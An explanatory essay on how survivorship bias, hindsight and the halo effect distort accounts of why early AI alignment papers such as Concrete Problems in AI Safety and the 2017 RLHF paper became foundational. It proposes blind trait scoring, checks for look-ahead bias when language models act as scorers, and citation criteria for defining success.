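# Survivorship bias in explaining which early AI alignment research became foundational

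## Why successful papers alone cannot show which traits predict success

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of it builds on a small number of papers from the second half of the 2010s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five practical research problems related to accidents in machine learning systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) is an early paper on training a model on people's judgements of its outputs, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, count the 2017 paper among four canonical papers on aligning AI with human values. Two years after the 2016 paper appeared, Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*,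 ranked it among the most important pieces on AI safety, and a 2026 blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls it "foundational".

People who explain why such papers lasted tend to credit three traits: a simple central idea that added few parts to what was already standard, a demonstration of the method or the predicted failure in a running system, and a problem stated in ordinary machine learning terms, without relying on claims about superintelligence. Part of this explanation appeared when the papers did. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced *Concrete Problems* by saying that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that concerns needed grounding in real machine learning research. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) described the same problems as "very practical". These announcements are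 good evidence of what the authors intended but poor evidence that the framing caused the paper's reception, because papers that nobody now cites may have been written with the same intent.

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only the cases that passed a filter. An analyst who averages the returns of investment funds still trading today leaves out the funds that closed, and so overstates what investors earned. For research papers, the filter is later influence. Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the management scholar Jerker Denrell gives his students the example that all successful executives brush their teeth. This may well be true, but it is useless as advice because unsuccessful executives brush their teeth too.

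### The two-by-two table

To find out whether a trait predicts success, an investigator has to sort papers both by outcome and by whether they have the trait, then count the papers in each of the four resulting groups. A paper is foundational if later work builds on it heavily, by a criterion fixed before anyone examines its traits. An alignment paper from the same years that falls below that criterion is classed as forgotten, whatever its quality.

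| | Foundational | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | a | b |
| Lacks the trait | c | d |

Three quantities follow from the counts:

- The base rate is the share of all papers that became foundational, whatever their traits: (a + c) / (a + b + c + d).
- The trait frequency is the share of a group that has the trait. Among foundational papers it is a / (a + c), and among forgotten papers b / (b + d).
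- The likelihood ratio is the trait frequency among foundational papers divided by the trait frequency among forgotten ones.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the trait is equally common in both groups, so it does not help predict which group a paper will end up in. A paper with the trait is more likely to succeed if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

Someone who studies only foundational papers can count how many have a trait (a) and how many lack it (c). An author choosing how to write a paper wants to know the chance of success given the trait, which is a / (a + b). Here b is the number of papers that had the trait but did not become foundational, which even a careful reading of the foundational papers can't reveal.

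Suppose that 10 of 110 alignment papers became foundational and that 9 of those 10 are simple. Whether this supports the idea that simplicity predicts success depends on how many of the 100 forgotten papers are also simple. The table below varies that number while keeping the 9 out of 10 fixed.

| | 30 forgotten papers are simple | 85 are simple | 95 are simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 | 0.90 / 0.85 = 1.06 | 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95 |
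| Chance that a simple paper is foundational | 9/39 = 23.1% | 9/94 = 9.6% | 9/104 = 8.7% |
| Chance that a paper that is not simple is foundational | 1/71 = 1.4% | 1/16 = 6.3% | 1/6 = 16.7% |
| Base rate | 10/110 = 9.1% | 10/110 = 9.1% | 10/110 = 9.1% |

If 30 forgotten papers are simple, knowing that a paper is simple raises its chance of being foundational from about 9% to 23%. If 85 are, the chance rises by half a percentage point. If 95 are, simplicity is a slight mark against a paper, even though nine of the ten great successes had it. (The figures for papers that are not simple rest on a single foundational paper and would swing widely if one more joined it.)

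Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds behind these chances. The starting odds are 10 foundational papers to 100 forgotten ones, or 0.1. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 0.3, which is the 9 to 30 in the first column. A ratio of 1.06 raises them to 0.106, or 9 to 85. Even if simplicity triples the odds, a simple paper is still more likely to be forgotten than not, because so few papers of any kind become foundational.

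The same arithmetic can also identify predictive traits that a study of successes would miss because most successes lack them. Suppose 3 of the 10 foundational papers and 5 of the 100 forgotten ones have some feature. Its likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, and 3 of the 8 papers that have it became foundational.

Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers that cite their four canonical papers, sorted them by citation count, and kept 94 that treated values as a central matter. They found that 79% of the 94 neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and that 87% use utility maximization, which treats what people want as a quantity for the system to maximize. These figures can't show whether leaving values undefined or using utility maximization helped a paper succeed, because there is no group of little-cited papers to compare with the 94. Smart and colleagues don't claim that either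 trait did. They were describing the dominant way of thinking in a literature, and influential papers are a reasonable sample for that purpose. Their sampling also affects the figures, because they found their papers by following citations to work on RLHF and related methods, and, as they point out, utility maximization is built into RLHF.

### Denrell and the undersampling of failure

The toothbrush example involves a trait that every success shares. Studying only successes can also mislead when a trait varies among them and an investigator checks whether the most successful cases have it more often. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, showed that a risky practice unrelated to performance across all firms may still go together with high performance among the firms that survived.

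Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015) use a simple model to show the mechanism in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*. Each firm's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution, and firms that fall below a threshold disappear. Some firms draw from a wider distribution than others. Among the survivors, firms with wider distributions perform better on average, even when the averages were the same before selection.

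Suppose 100 cautious firms and 100 risky ones both have an average performance of 0. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is 1 for the cautious firms and 2 for the risky ones. If every firm that scores below −1 goes out of business, about 16 cautious firms and 31 risky ones fail. The risky group loses its worst results, which were much lower than any in the cautious group, but keeps its best results, which were much higher. The 84 cautious survivors therefore average about 0.29, and the 69 risky survivors about 1.02. An observer who compares only the survivors will conclude that taking risks improves performance, even though it had no effect on the original average and nearly doubled the failure rate.

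Krakovsky reports that the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and able to win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that anyone who wanted "to fail spectacularly" would need the same qualities, since a founder who gives up early or cannot raise money loses little. He sees the same weakness in the popular advice to concentrate on one core business, because some firms that concentrated on one product did very badly over time.

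Applying the example of the firms to papers requires some care, because most of the firms cleared a low bar, while foundational papers clear a very high one. If the bar in the same example is set at +2, about 2 of the 100 cautious cases clear it, compared with about 16 of the risky ones. A trait that widens the spread of outcomes therefore does predict foundational status, and a complete two-by-two table would correctly show a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. This does not mean that the trait makes papers more influential on average, since the example assumes that it does not. An author who adopts it has a better chance of a great success but also a greater risk of having no influence at all. It is unknown whether simplicity, a demonstration or a mainstream framing works like this, but a paper that relies entirely on one stripped-down idea is at least a plausible candidate.

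Missing records make the problem worse for firms, because failed companies close or change their approach and information about what they did becomes scarce. Papers are less affected, since a published paper with three citations is usually still there to read, although a draft that its author abandoned may not be. Denrell's other concern, as Krakovsky describes it, is that people use different words for the same conduct once they know how it turned out, so a bold decision becomes visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not. This concern applies fully to papers. Readers could easily call an alignment paper "simple" if it became foundational and "simplistic" if it did not.

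*The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (Denrell and Kovács, 2015) measured what happens when researchers leave out the failures, in a setting similar to citation counts. The study followed 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* between 1990 and 2006, only 3.28% of which reached ten or more mentions in a year. It estimated what drives a word's popularity, first from the full set and then from samples of words that had once been popular. In the selected samples, the estimated effect of a recent rise in popularity (momentum) was too large and the effect of competition too small. In simulations, selection produced an apparent momentum effect even where the true effect was zero. The study examined features of a word's career, such as its past popularity, rather than qualities visible on its first day, so it shows that the bias is real and can be sizeable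 but is not evidence about simplicity.

Studying only the greatest successes does not solve the problem and may make it worse. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) describes a model in which half of all new firms have high skill, each firm's performance is its skill plus luck, and new firms replace the worst 10% each period. If luck follows a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If luck is fixed at the start and comes from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, the share rises for a while and then falls back towards one half. Firms that have lasted 100 periods are then less likely to be skilled than firms that have lasted 20, because only firms with extreme performance last that long, and extreme performance comes mostly from luck. This decline does not occur if each firm draws new luck every period. Early attention that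 keeps attracting more attention would be lasting luck, so the most cited papers may be the least reliable guide to what a good paper looks like.

### Necessary traits and predictive traits

When Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also looked at failures, they said no, because they were interested in success. A better defence of their method is that successful cases alone can test whether a trait is necessary. If someone claims that no alignment paper becomes foundational without a working demonstration, a single foundational paper without one refutes the claim, whatever the forgotten papers were like. In the invented example, the one foundational paper that is not simple shows that simplicity was not required.

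A list of successful papers can help refute the claim that a trait is necessary for success, since one foundational paper without the trait is a counterexample. Establishing that the trait is necessary is much harder. Even if only 80% of foundational papers had the trait, all ten papers in a sample of ten would have it about one time in nine (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). The list's use is also narrow because most people who credit simplicity or a demonstration claim only that the trait helped, which one counterexample can't refute.

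A trait may also be necessary and have almost no predictive value. If all ten foundational papers have the trait, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the trait's frequency among forgotten papers. This ratio cannot fall below 1, so having a necessary trait never makes a paper less likely to be foundational. But if 85 of the 100 forgotten papers also have the trait, the ratio is only 1.18, and 10 of the 95 papers with the trait are foundational, or 10.5%. If all 100 have it, the ratio is exactly 1, as with the toothbrushes. An author who knows that a trait is necessary knows not to leave it out, but how much including it helps depends on how many forgotten papers also included it.

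Experienced researchers can partly correct for survivorship bias by recalling what the forgotten papers were like, but their memories are also biased toward successful papers. Anyone who was reading alignment papers in 2016 has some sense of how many came with a running system, and if few did, the demonstrations in the famous ones are some evidence that demonstrations helped. But researchers who came to the field later will mostly have read the papers that other people kept citing, and even those who were there at the time are likely to remember those papers best.

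## Defining and scoring simplicity, demonstrations and mainstream framing

To fill in the two-by-two table, an investigator needs a rule for deciding whether a paper has a trait, and the rule has to work the same way on famous and forgotten papers. The reasons people give for the success of early alignment papers can suggest such rules, but they vary in quality as evidence. What a paper's authors wrote in the week it appeared is better evidence than what they remember years later, because it predates the paper's success, which may well influence their memories.

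### Statements at publication and later recollections

Mainstream framing is the trait best documented at the time. In his June 2016 announcement of *Concrete Problems*, Olah called for grounding in real machine learning research and described the five problems as minor for the moment but important for future systems. Amodei and colleagues explained in the paper that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. They thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them invited imprecise speculation. They had to win over machine learning researchers, many of whom, according to OpenAI's announcement, wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet.

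Ten weeks later Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, explained the choice in an interview with Conn (2016), in *Transcript*. He had found Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about AI smarter than humans thought-provoking, but as a researcher he wanted to keep to the kinds of systems people had already built. The paper was meant to fill a "middle space" between those warnings and a scattered technical literature. Conn introduced it as "well-received", so even this account contains a little hindsight, though much less than an account given ten years later would.

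The evidence on demonstrations comes partly from the time of publication and partly from later recollection. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that others had already considered their basic approach and that their key contribution was to scale it up, so they were already crediting the working system more than the idea. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalled that he had considered using synthetic feedback, where a program replaces the human judge, but that Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that real human feedback would be "more compelling". The 2017 paper reported experiments with both. Christiano also argued that it is hard to interest most audiences in a speculative problem that RLHF would fail to fix if nobody has built RLHF or observed the problem.

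In the same post, Christiano wrote that the "simplest plausible strategies" for alignment have people evaluate a model's actions and then train the model to produce actions that people rate highly. He contrasted this with trying to specify human values formally. He expected simple versions to run into problems, and he worked on RLHF partly to interest other people in fixing them. More ambitious methods were not yet practical because they also needed expensive human feedback, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on such feedback was impractical. This account explains why the project was simple, but Christiano does not claim in the post that simplicity made the paper influential.

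The post also appeared soon after ChatGPT made RLHF famous, and Christiano was answering critics who thought the method had done more harm than good. Both circumstances could make the 2017 decisions look wiser than they seemed at the time.

Simplicity may hurt a paper at first. Some machine learning researchers complain that conference reviewers favour complicated methods and discourage simple ones that work. This is only their impression, but it is a reason to score preprints as well as accepted papers, since the study would otherwise miss any simple papers that reviewers rejected.

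### A three-point scale for each trait

The scales below turn these accounts into criteria that two people can apply separately. Scorers use the first public version of a paper and ignore later revisions, talks and follow-up work. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) also needed early versions of the finance papers they studied in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*. They took the texts from conference programmes because the working-paper site SSRN offers only the latest version of each paper.

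| Score | Simplicity | Demonstration | Mainstream framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Four or more new parts, or a new formalism that readers must learn first | No running system, only arguments, proofs, thought experiments or proposed experiments | A problem that makes sense only if AI far exceeds human ability |
| 1 | Two or three new parts | A running system in a toy setting built for the paper, or with a stand-in for the part that the main claim is about | Ordinary machine learning terms, but a case for the work that relies on superintelligence |
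| 2 | No more than one new part | A running system on tasks that other researchers already used, with no such stand-in | Ordinary machine learning terms, and a case for the work that holds for present or near-term systems |

A part counts as standard if the authors can cite earlier work for it and someone other than its inventors had already used it. Everything else the method needs counts as new. Simplicity therefore depends on the date. A part that was new in 2015 may have been standard by 2018, so scorers need a short reference sheet listing the parts in common use each year.

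The rule about stand-ins comes from Christiano's choice between real and synthetic feedback. An experiment with synthetic feedback alone would score 1, because it could have shown that the algorithm learns from a practical number of judgements, but not that people can supply judgements good enough to learn from.

The exact thresholds are somewhat arbitrary; three new parts could reasonably score 0, for example. But the investigator needs to fix them before scoring begins, along with the cut-off that turns three levels into a yes or no for the two-by-two table. Someone who tries both cut-offs and reports whichever makes the trait look more predictive is more likely to report a pattern that arose by chance.

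None of the scales measures quality. A theorem scores 0 for demonstration even if it is worth more than any experiment of its year.

### *Concrete Problems* as a worked example

*Concrete Problems* scores 2 on framing. Amodei and colleagues discuss accidents in terms of supervised classification and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does), and mention superintelligent agents mainly to set them aside. They expect the problems to grow more important as AI advances, which might make a scorer hesitate. But much of their case rests on trends visible in 2016, such as more complex environments and more autonomous systems, and would hold without superintelligence.

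"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" scores 0 for demonstration. Its running example is a fictional cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or hide a mess instead of cleaning it. Each of the five main sections proposes experiments, but the paper includes no results from them.

Simplicity is harder to score because the paper has no central method. Its main idea is to sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, chosen the right one but found it impractical to check often, or chosen one that was right and could be checked often enough, but the system still did harm while learning. This scores 2 if counted as one classification built from standard concepts. A scorer who counted each of the five problems as a separate part, or who counted the proposed remedies, would give 0, since the section on side effects alone discusses five approaches.

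The scoring manual therefore needs a rule for papers without a method, such as "count what is needed to state the central claim, and ignore the length of any list". The rule has to be written before anyone scores this paper, because an investigator who writes it afterwards can choose the count that gives a famous paper the expected score.

*Concrete Problems* scores zero for demonstration, so if it meets the criterion for a foundational paper, a demonstration was not necessary for success.

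Asking whether a paper has a "clear idea" is a looser test than these scales, and it is hard to think of an influential paper that would fail it. *Concrete Problems* passes because its idea is that researchers can work on safety with today's systems, and the 2017 paper passes because its idea is to train a system on people's preferences. Hundreds of later authors have had to summarize each of these papers in a sentence, and after enough repetition any such sentence sounds clear. A forgotten paper also has a main idea in its abstract, but no one has spent years polishing the wording. Scorers can catch a definition like this by trying, before they start, to name a famous paper that would score 0. If they can't, the definition probably describes success.

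### Hindsight bias and the halo effect

Even a good definition leaves borderline cases, and people may judge them differently when they know how things turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read about little-known episodes, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. He told some groups nothing about the result and told each of the others that a different one of the four had occurred. Students who weren't told a result gave a British victory an average chance of about 34%, compared with about 57% among those told that the British had won. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the result did little to remove the effect.

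Fischhoff also asked people which facts in the passage were relevant, and their answers again depended on which outcome they believed had happened. This matters even more for scoring traits. A reader who knows that RLHF became standard will notice the part of the 2017 paper that later work kept, a model that learns to predict human preferences. The same reader may overlook the paper's method for choosing which comparisons to ask about, which made results worse on some tasks, so the paper seems to have fewer parts than it did in 2017.

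The halo effect is a related error, in which a good overall impression raises the ratings of particular qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on unrelated ones too. In *The Halo Effect* (2007), the business scholar Phil Rosenzweig argued that much writing about successful companies makes this error. While the share price of the network equipment maker Cisco was rising, the business press praised the company for its attention to customers and its skill in buying other firms. After the price collapsed, journalists called it arrogant towards customers and careless in its acquisitions, though it had changed little.

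Rosenzweig's best evidence is an experiment by Barry Staw, published in 1975. Staw asked small groups to forecast a company's sales and earnings from its accounts, then told each group at random that it had done well or badly. People told that their group had done well described it as more cohesive, better at communicating and more motivated. Because Staw assigned the results at random, real differences between the groups can't explain the ratings.

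An author's reputation can similarly affect judgements of research. Lu and colleagues cite a field experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance manuscript when it carried only an unknown author's name, compared with 23% when it carried only a Nobel laureate's. A count of new parts should be harder to sway than these overall verdicts, but the size of the gap is a good reason to hide names.

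A small bias in scoring borderline cases can make simplicity appear to predict which papers became foundational when it doesn't. Suppose that among both foundational and forgotten papers, 40% are plainly simple, 40% are plainly not, and 20% could go either way. A scorer who counts borderline papers as simple only when they are foundational will rate 60% of the foundational papers as simple, but only 40% of the forgotten ones. The likelihood ratio will then be 1.5, when the true value is 1.

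Scoring errors unrelated to a paper's fate are less harmful, because they pull the ratio towards 1. In the invented example where 90% of foundational papers and 30% of forgotten ones are simple, scorers who misjudge one paper in ten in each direction would record 82% and 34%, lowering the ratio from 3 to 2.4. Blind scoring makes errors more likely to be unrelated to a paper's fate, though it does not prevent them.

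### Blind scoring by two people

Someone who takes no part in the scoring should prepare the papers by removing titles, authors, affiliations, acknowledgements and anything that reveals later reception. They should also remove exact dates, but tell scorers which year's reference sheet to use. They then mix the foundational and forgotten papers in random order. Two people practise on papers from outside the study, then score the real set separately, and a third person settles their disagreements.

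The investigator should report how well the two scorers agreed before the third person stepped in. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people who both give mostly zeros will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table below shows invented demonstration scores from two people for 100 papers.

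| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | 50 | 6 | 0 | 56 |
| A gives 1 | 8 | 14 | 4 | 26 |
| A gives 2 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 58 | 24 | 18 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 50 + 14 + 14 = 78 papers. Chance agreement is the product of their proportions for each score, added together: 0.56 × 0.58 + 0.26 × 0.24 + 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.42. Kappa is (0.78 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.62. A common convention calls 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but the labels are arbitrary. Ordinary kappa also counts a 0 against a 2 the same as a 0 against a 1. A weighted version that counts a one-step difference as half a disagreement suits an ordered scale better and gives 0.72 here.

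Kappa also shows that scorers can agree on the "clear idea" question nearly all the time just because they nearly always say yes. Suppose each scorer answers yes for 95 of 100 papers, and they agree on 92. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is only about 0.16.

Masking doesn't fully hide a paper's identity. Anyone who works on alignment will recognize the cleaning robot and its vase within a page, even with the title removed. Recruiting machine learning researchers who know little of the field's history helps, as does asking them afterwards which papers they recognized. Dropping those papers would be a mistake, because most of them will be foundational and there are few foundational papers to begin with. It is better for one person to copy out the bare facts (the components, the experiments, the sentences that justify the work) and for another to score from that list alone.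 The first person's choices can still be biased, but the second has much less information from which to recognize the paper.

Authors' names, at least, are hard for people to guess. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) showed twenty graduate researchers the titles and abstracts of machine learning papers, with five possible authors for each. The participants ranked the correct author first only 11% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, did so 42% of the time.

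The model did less well when the false candidates came from a database that matched research profiles more closely. Its shortlist averaged 2.78 of the five names and included the true author 51.5% of the time. Drawing that many names at random would do about as well (2.78 / 5 ≈ 56%). Early alignment research was a small field in which many people worked on related problems, so masking may protect the identity of obscure authors fairly well, but it will do little for widely read papers.

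### Language models as scorers

Language models can now apply a scoring manual to thousands of papers, far more than two people could read. But the leading models have trained on text written long after 2020, including text about which alignment papers succeeded, and this can bias their scores. Finance researchers face the same problem when they test a model's forecasts on old data, and they call it look-ahead bias.

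In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) tested for this bias using events that nobody could have predicted. They gave a model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from late 2019 and asked what risks each firm faced in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. A model given candidates' biographies also picked the winners of very close US House elections with 70–80% accuracy. Tests like these can prove that later knowledge has leaked into an answer, but they cannot rule it out.

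Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) provide some direct evidence for research papers. In *LLM-Metrics*, they tested 17 models on the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The models answered slightly more accurately about papers with more citations, with a rank correlation of 0.15. Some of the test was poorly designed. For example, the sample question about titles contains its own answer. The correlation is weak, but the papers were recent, so there was little time for discussion of them to enter the models' training data. By contrast, the training data of a 2026 model includes ten years of discussion of *Concrete Problems*.

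Recognizing a paper is harmful only if it changes the trait scores, and studies of author names disagree on whether it would. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) found that GPT, Gemma and LLaMA models rated economics papers higher under famous authors' names than without names. GPT's ratings were about 0.39 points higher with top male authors' names. Claude was the exception, although it too favoured papers attributed to MIT and Harvard. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no effect in two other models. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, gave mean scores of 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious names and 7.38 with obscure ones. The effect seems to depend on the model and perhaps the task, so an investigator needs to test the model being used.

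These experiments changed the author and measured overall ratings, so they do not show how much knowing a paper's later influence would shift its simplicity score. Using Staw's design, an investigator could take papers that the model does not appear to know, randomly assign them invented citation histories, and see whether those described as influential score higher for simplicity. The same test would work on people.

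### Reducing look-ahead bias

Telling a model not to use information about later events is the easiest remedy and one of the least reliable. Sarkar and Vafa found that it did not eliminate the leaks. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that models could still reproduce economic and financial data accurately after such an instruction.

Masking does not fully work either. After Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from passages of investor calls, a model could still identify 70% of the firms. Masking can also remove information that a scorer needs. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a firm laying off 10,000 people, which may be bad news from a struggling retailer and good news from a profitable technology company. A scorer cannot tell the two announcements apart once the name and number are removed.

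To separate this loss from the removal of bias, they used documents from after the models' training cut-off, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. The models still predicted credit downgrades better from the original texts than from the masked ones. Masking the names of benchmarks in alignment papers carries the same risk. A scorer who reads "the system learned to play GAME_1" can't tell whether other researchers already used that task, and the difference between a demonstration score of 2 and a 1 depends on this.

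*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes exchanging identifying details for similar ones from other texts, so one common benchmark could replace another. An investigator can also measure how much masking changes the scores. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) scored analysts' reports with two kinds of information masked, with only one masked, and with neither masked. If restoring the names raises the scores of foundational papers but leaves those of forgotten papers unchanged, either recognition is inflating the scores or the mask was hiding something relevant. A person then needs to read those papers to determine which.

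Another approach is to use a model trained only on text from before the outcome was known. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. The 2015 model's training text contains nothing about *Concrete Problems*, provided that the text is dated correctly. However, each model has only 1.3 billion parameters. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reached 4 billion parameters and came close to the 2023 model LLaMA-7B on common-sense reasoning and language comprehension. A model at that level is still far less capable than the leading models of 2026, and may not be able to count the new parts of a technical method.

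A scorer also has to follow a manual. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) trained dated models to follow instructions, then checked for leaks of later information by asking who won US presidential elections. The version whose training data ended in 1999 got all five later elections wrong, as expected if nothing had leaked.

Even a strict cut-off can leave survivorship bias in place. Sarkar and Vafa point out that a collection of old text can reveal information about the future if someone chose its contents later, as with a collection of news about firms that went on to survive. Old blog posts and discussions about alignment raise the same concern, since people may have been more likely to preserve those about papers that became famous.

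Rather than train a new model, Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust an existing one while it writes. They fine-tune one small model on the material to forget and another on material to keep. Wherever the two small models disagree about the next word, the method shifts the large model's choice towards the one tuned on what to keep:

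adjusted score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. In their tests, a 27-billion-parameter model recalled far fewer of the company mergers it had memorized, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. However, the correction can turn into noise if the small models would format the answer differently, which could be a problem when the whole answer is a 0, 1 or 2. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also avoids retraining. It checks each of a model's claims for later knowledge and limits the documents the model can look up to those from before the date in question. This suits a scorer that has to justify each score, because any mention of a paper's influence in the justification shows that the scorer used later knowledge.

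An investigator can also measure the remaining problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) first tests whether a model remembers an outcome, then whether that memory affects its forecast. For trait scores, the second step would test whether the model gives the papers it remembers best higher simplicity scores than blind human scorers do. Finding no memory in the first step is only weak evidence that there is none because, as *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out, a failed attempt to draw out a memory shows only that one way of asking didn't work.

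Papers whose outcomes were decided after the model's training cut-off give the cleanest test. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, referee papers from 2024 finance conferences, then checked which ones the top three journals published within two years. When asked about the outcomes, the model reported no knowledge of them for 90% of the papers, even when given the authors' names. An overall score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 44% higher chance of publication, or 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%. The scores for correctness and clear exposition helped predict publication, but those for originality and significance did not. GPT-5, a newer model, showed the same pattern. The result is suggestive at best, because only 18 of the 276 papers reached the top journals and publication is not the same as lasting influence.

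If a model's judgement of "significance" identified which older alignment papers, such as those from 2016, became foundational, memory would be a more likely explanation than insight.

Nobody can run this test on the early alignment papers with a leading model, because its training data already shows which ones became foundational. A practical compromise is for two people to blindly score a random sample of foundational papers and another of forgotten ones, while the model scores every paper. The investigator can then compare the model's scores with the human scores separately for each group. If the model scores both groups higher than the humans do, or both lower, by the same amount, its errors are probably of the less harmful kind. If it scores only the foundational papers higher, the trait will look more predictive than it is.

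## Deciding which papers count as foundational and which as forgotten

The rows of the two-by-two table come from scoring papers' traits, and the columns depend on what it means for later work to build heavily on a paper. It could mean that many papers cite it, that alignment researchers in particular cite it, that companies use its method, or that experts judge it important. A paper can pass one of these tests and fail another, and having a particular trait directly helps a paper pass some of them.

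### Citations from all papers

Counting citations is quick and easy to repeat. But it gives a passing mention the same weight as a citation from a paper whose whole method depends on the earlier one, and it misses methods so standard that people no longer cite where they came from.

Raw citation counts also depend on a paper's age and field. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) gives the example of a 2005 paper with 25 citations and a 2010 paper with ten. The newer paper may well have had more impact, since the older one had five extra years to collect citations. *Source normalized indicators of citation impact* (2012) reports that the average number of citations per paper can differ more than tenfold between fields, as it does between cell biology and mathematics.

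An alignment paper's framing affects how many people might cite it. Any machine learning researcher might cite a paper written in ordinary machine learning terms, while a paper about superintelligent agents will mostly interest alignment researchers, who are far fewer. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, and counted 2,328 of them, about 4%, as AI safety papers.

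Suppose that 50 early alignment papers have a mainstream framing and 50 do not, and that alignment researchers find the two groups equally useful. In each group, 5 papers get at least 200 citations from alignment papers, 15 get between 40 and 199, and 30 get fewer than 40. Now suppose that 0.3% of the 53,466 other papers cite each paper with a mainstream framing, which adds 160 citations, and that none cite the other 50. A paper counts as foundational if it has at least 200 citations.

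| | Citations from alignment papers only | All citations |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational papers with mainstream framing | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Foundational papers without it | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Trait frequency among foundational papers | 5/10 = 50% | 20/25 = 80% |
| Trait frequency among forgotten papers | 45/90 = 50% | 30/75 = 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 2 |

The likelihood ratio doubles even though alignment researchers used both groups of papers equally. Concluding that mainstream framing makes alignment papers more useful to the field would be circular, because the measure of success partly measures the framing. The extra citations are still real, and total citations may be the right measure for someone who wants to know how to reach machine learning researchers.

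The standard corrections for differences between fields don't solve this. One is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's data project ETO, reports an average of 28 citations for AI safety articles and 16 for AI articles in general. A paper with 56 citations therefore scores 2 as a safety paper but 3.5 as a general AI paper. An investigator who classifies papers with a mainstream framing as general AI would give them a second advantage.

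*Normalization at the field level* (2010) recommends fractional counting, in which a citation from a paper with six references counts as 1/6 and one from a paper with 40 counts as 1/40. This corrects for fields with longer reference lists, but not for fields with more papers. If every citing paper in the example had 40 references, the totals and the cut-off would all be divided by 40, and the ratio would still be 2.

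### Citations from alignment papers only

Counting only the citations from alignment papers removes the extra 160, but someone has to decide which citing papers count as alignment papers. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that no authoritative definition of AI safety research existed, so staff labelled articles by hand and trained a classifier on their labels. ETO used a deliberately broad definition and found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. The conference count is much smaller, partly because it covers only three conferences and partly because it uses a narrower definition.

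The boundary between alignment research and ordinary product development matters a lot for the 2017 RLHF paper, because many later papers use RLHF to make chatbots more helpful and could count as either.

A count limited to conferences may still favour mainstream framing. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* acknowledges that such a count leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. Only 27 of the 2,328 papers it counts are on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an ideal agent would be. Few papers at these conferences would be likely to cite an early paper on that subject, even if many people discussed it elsewhere.

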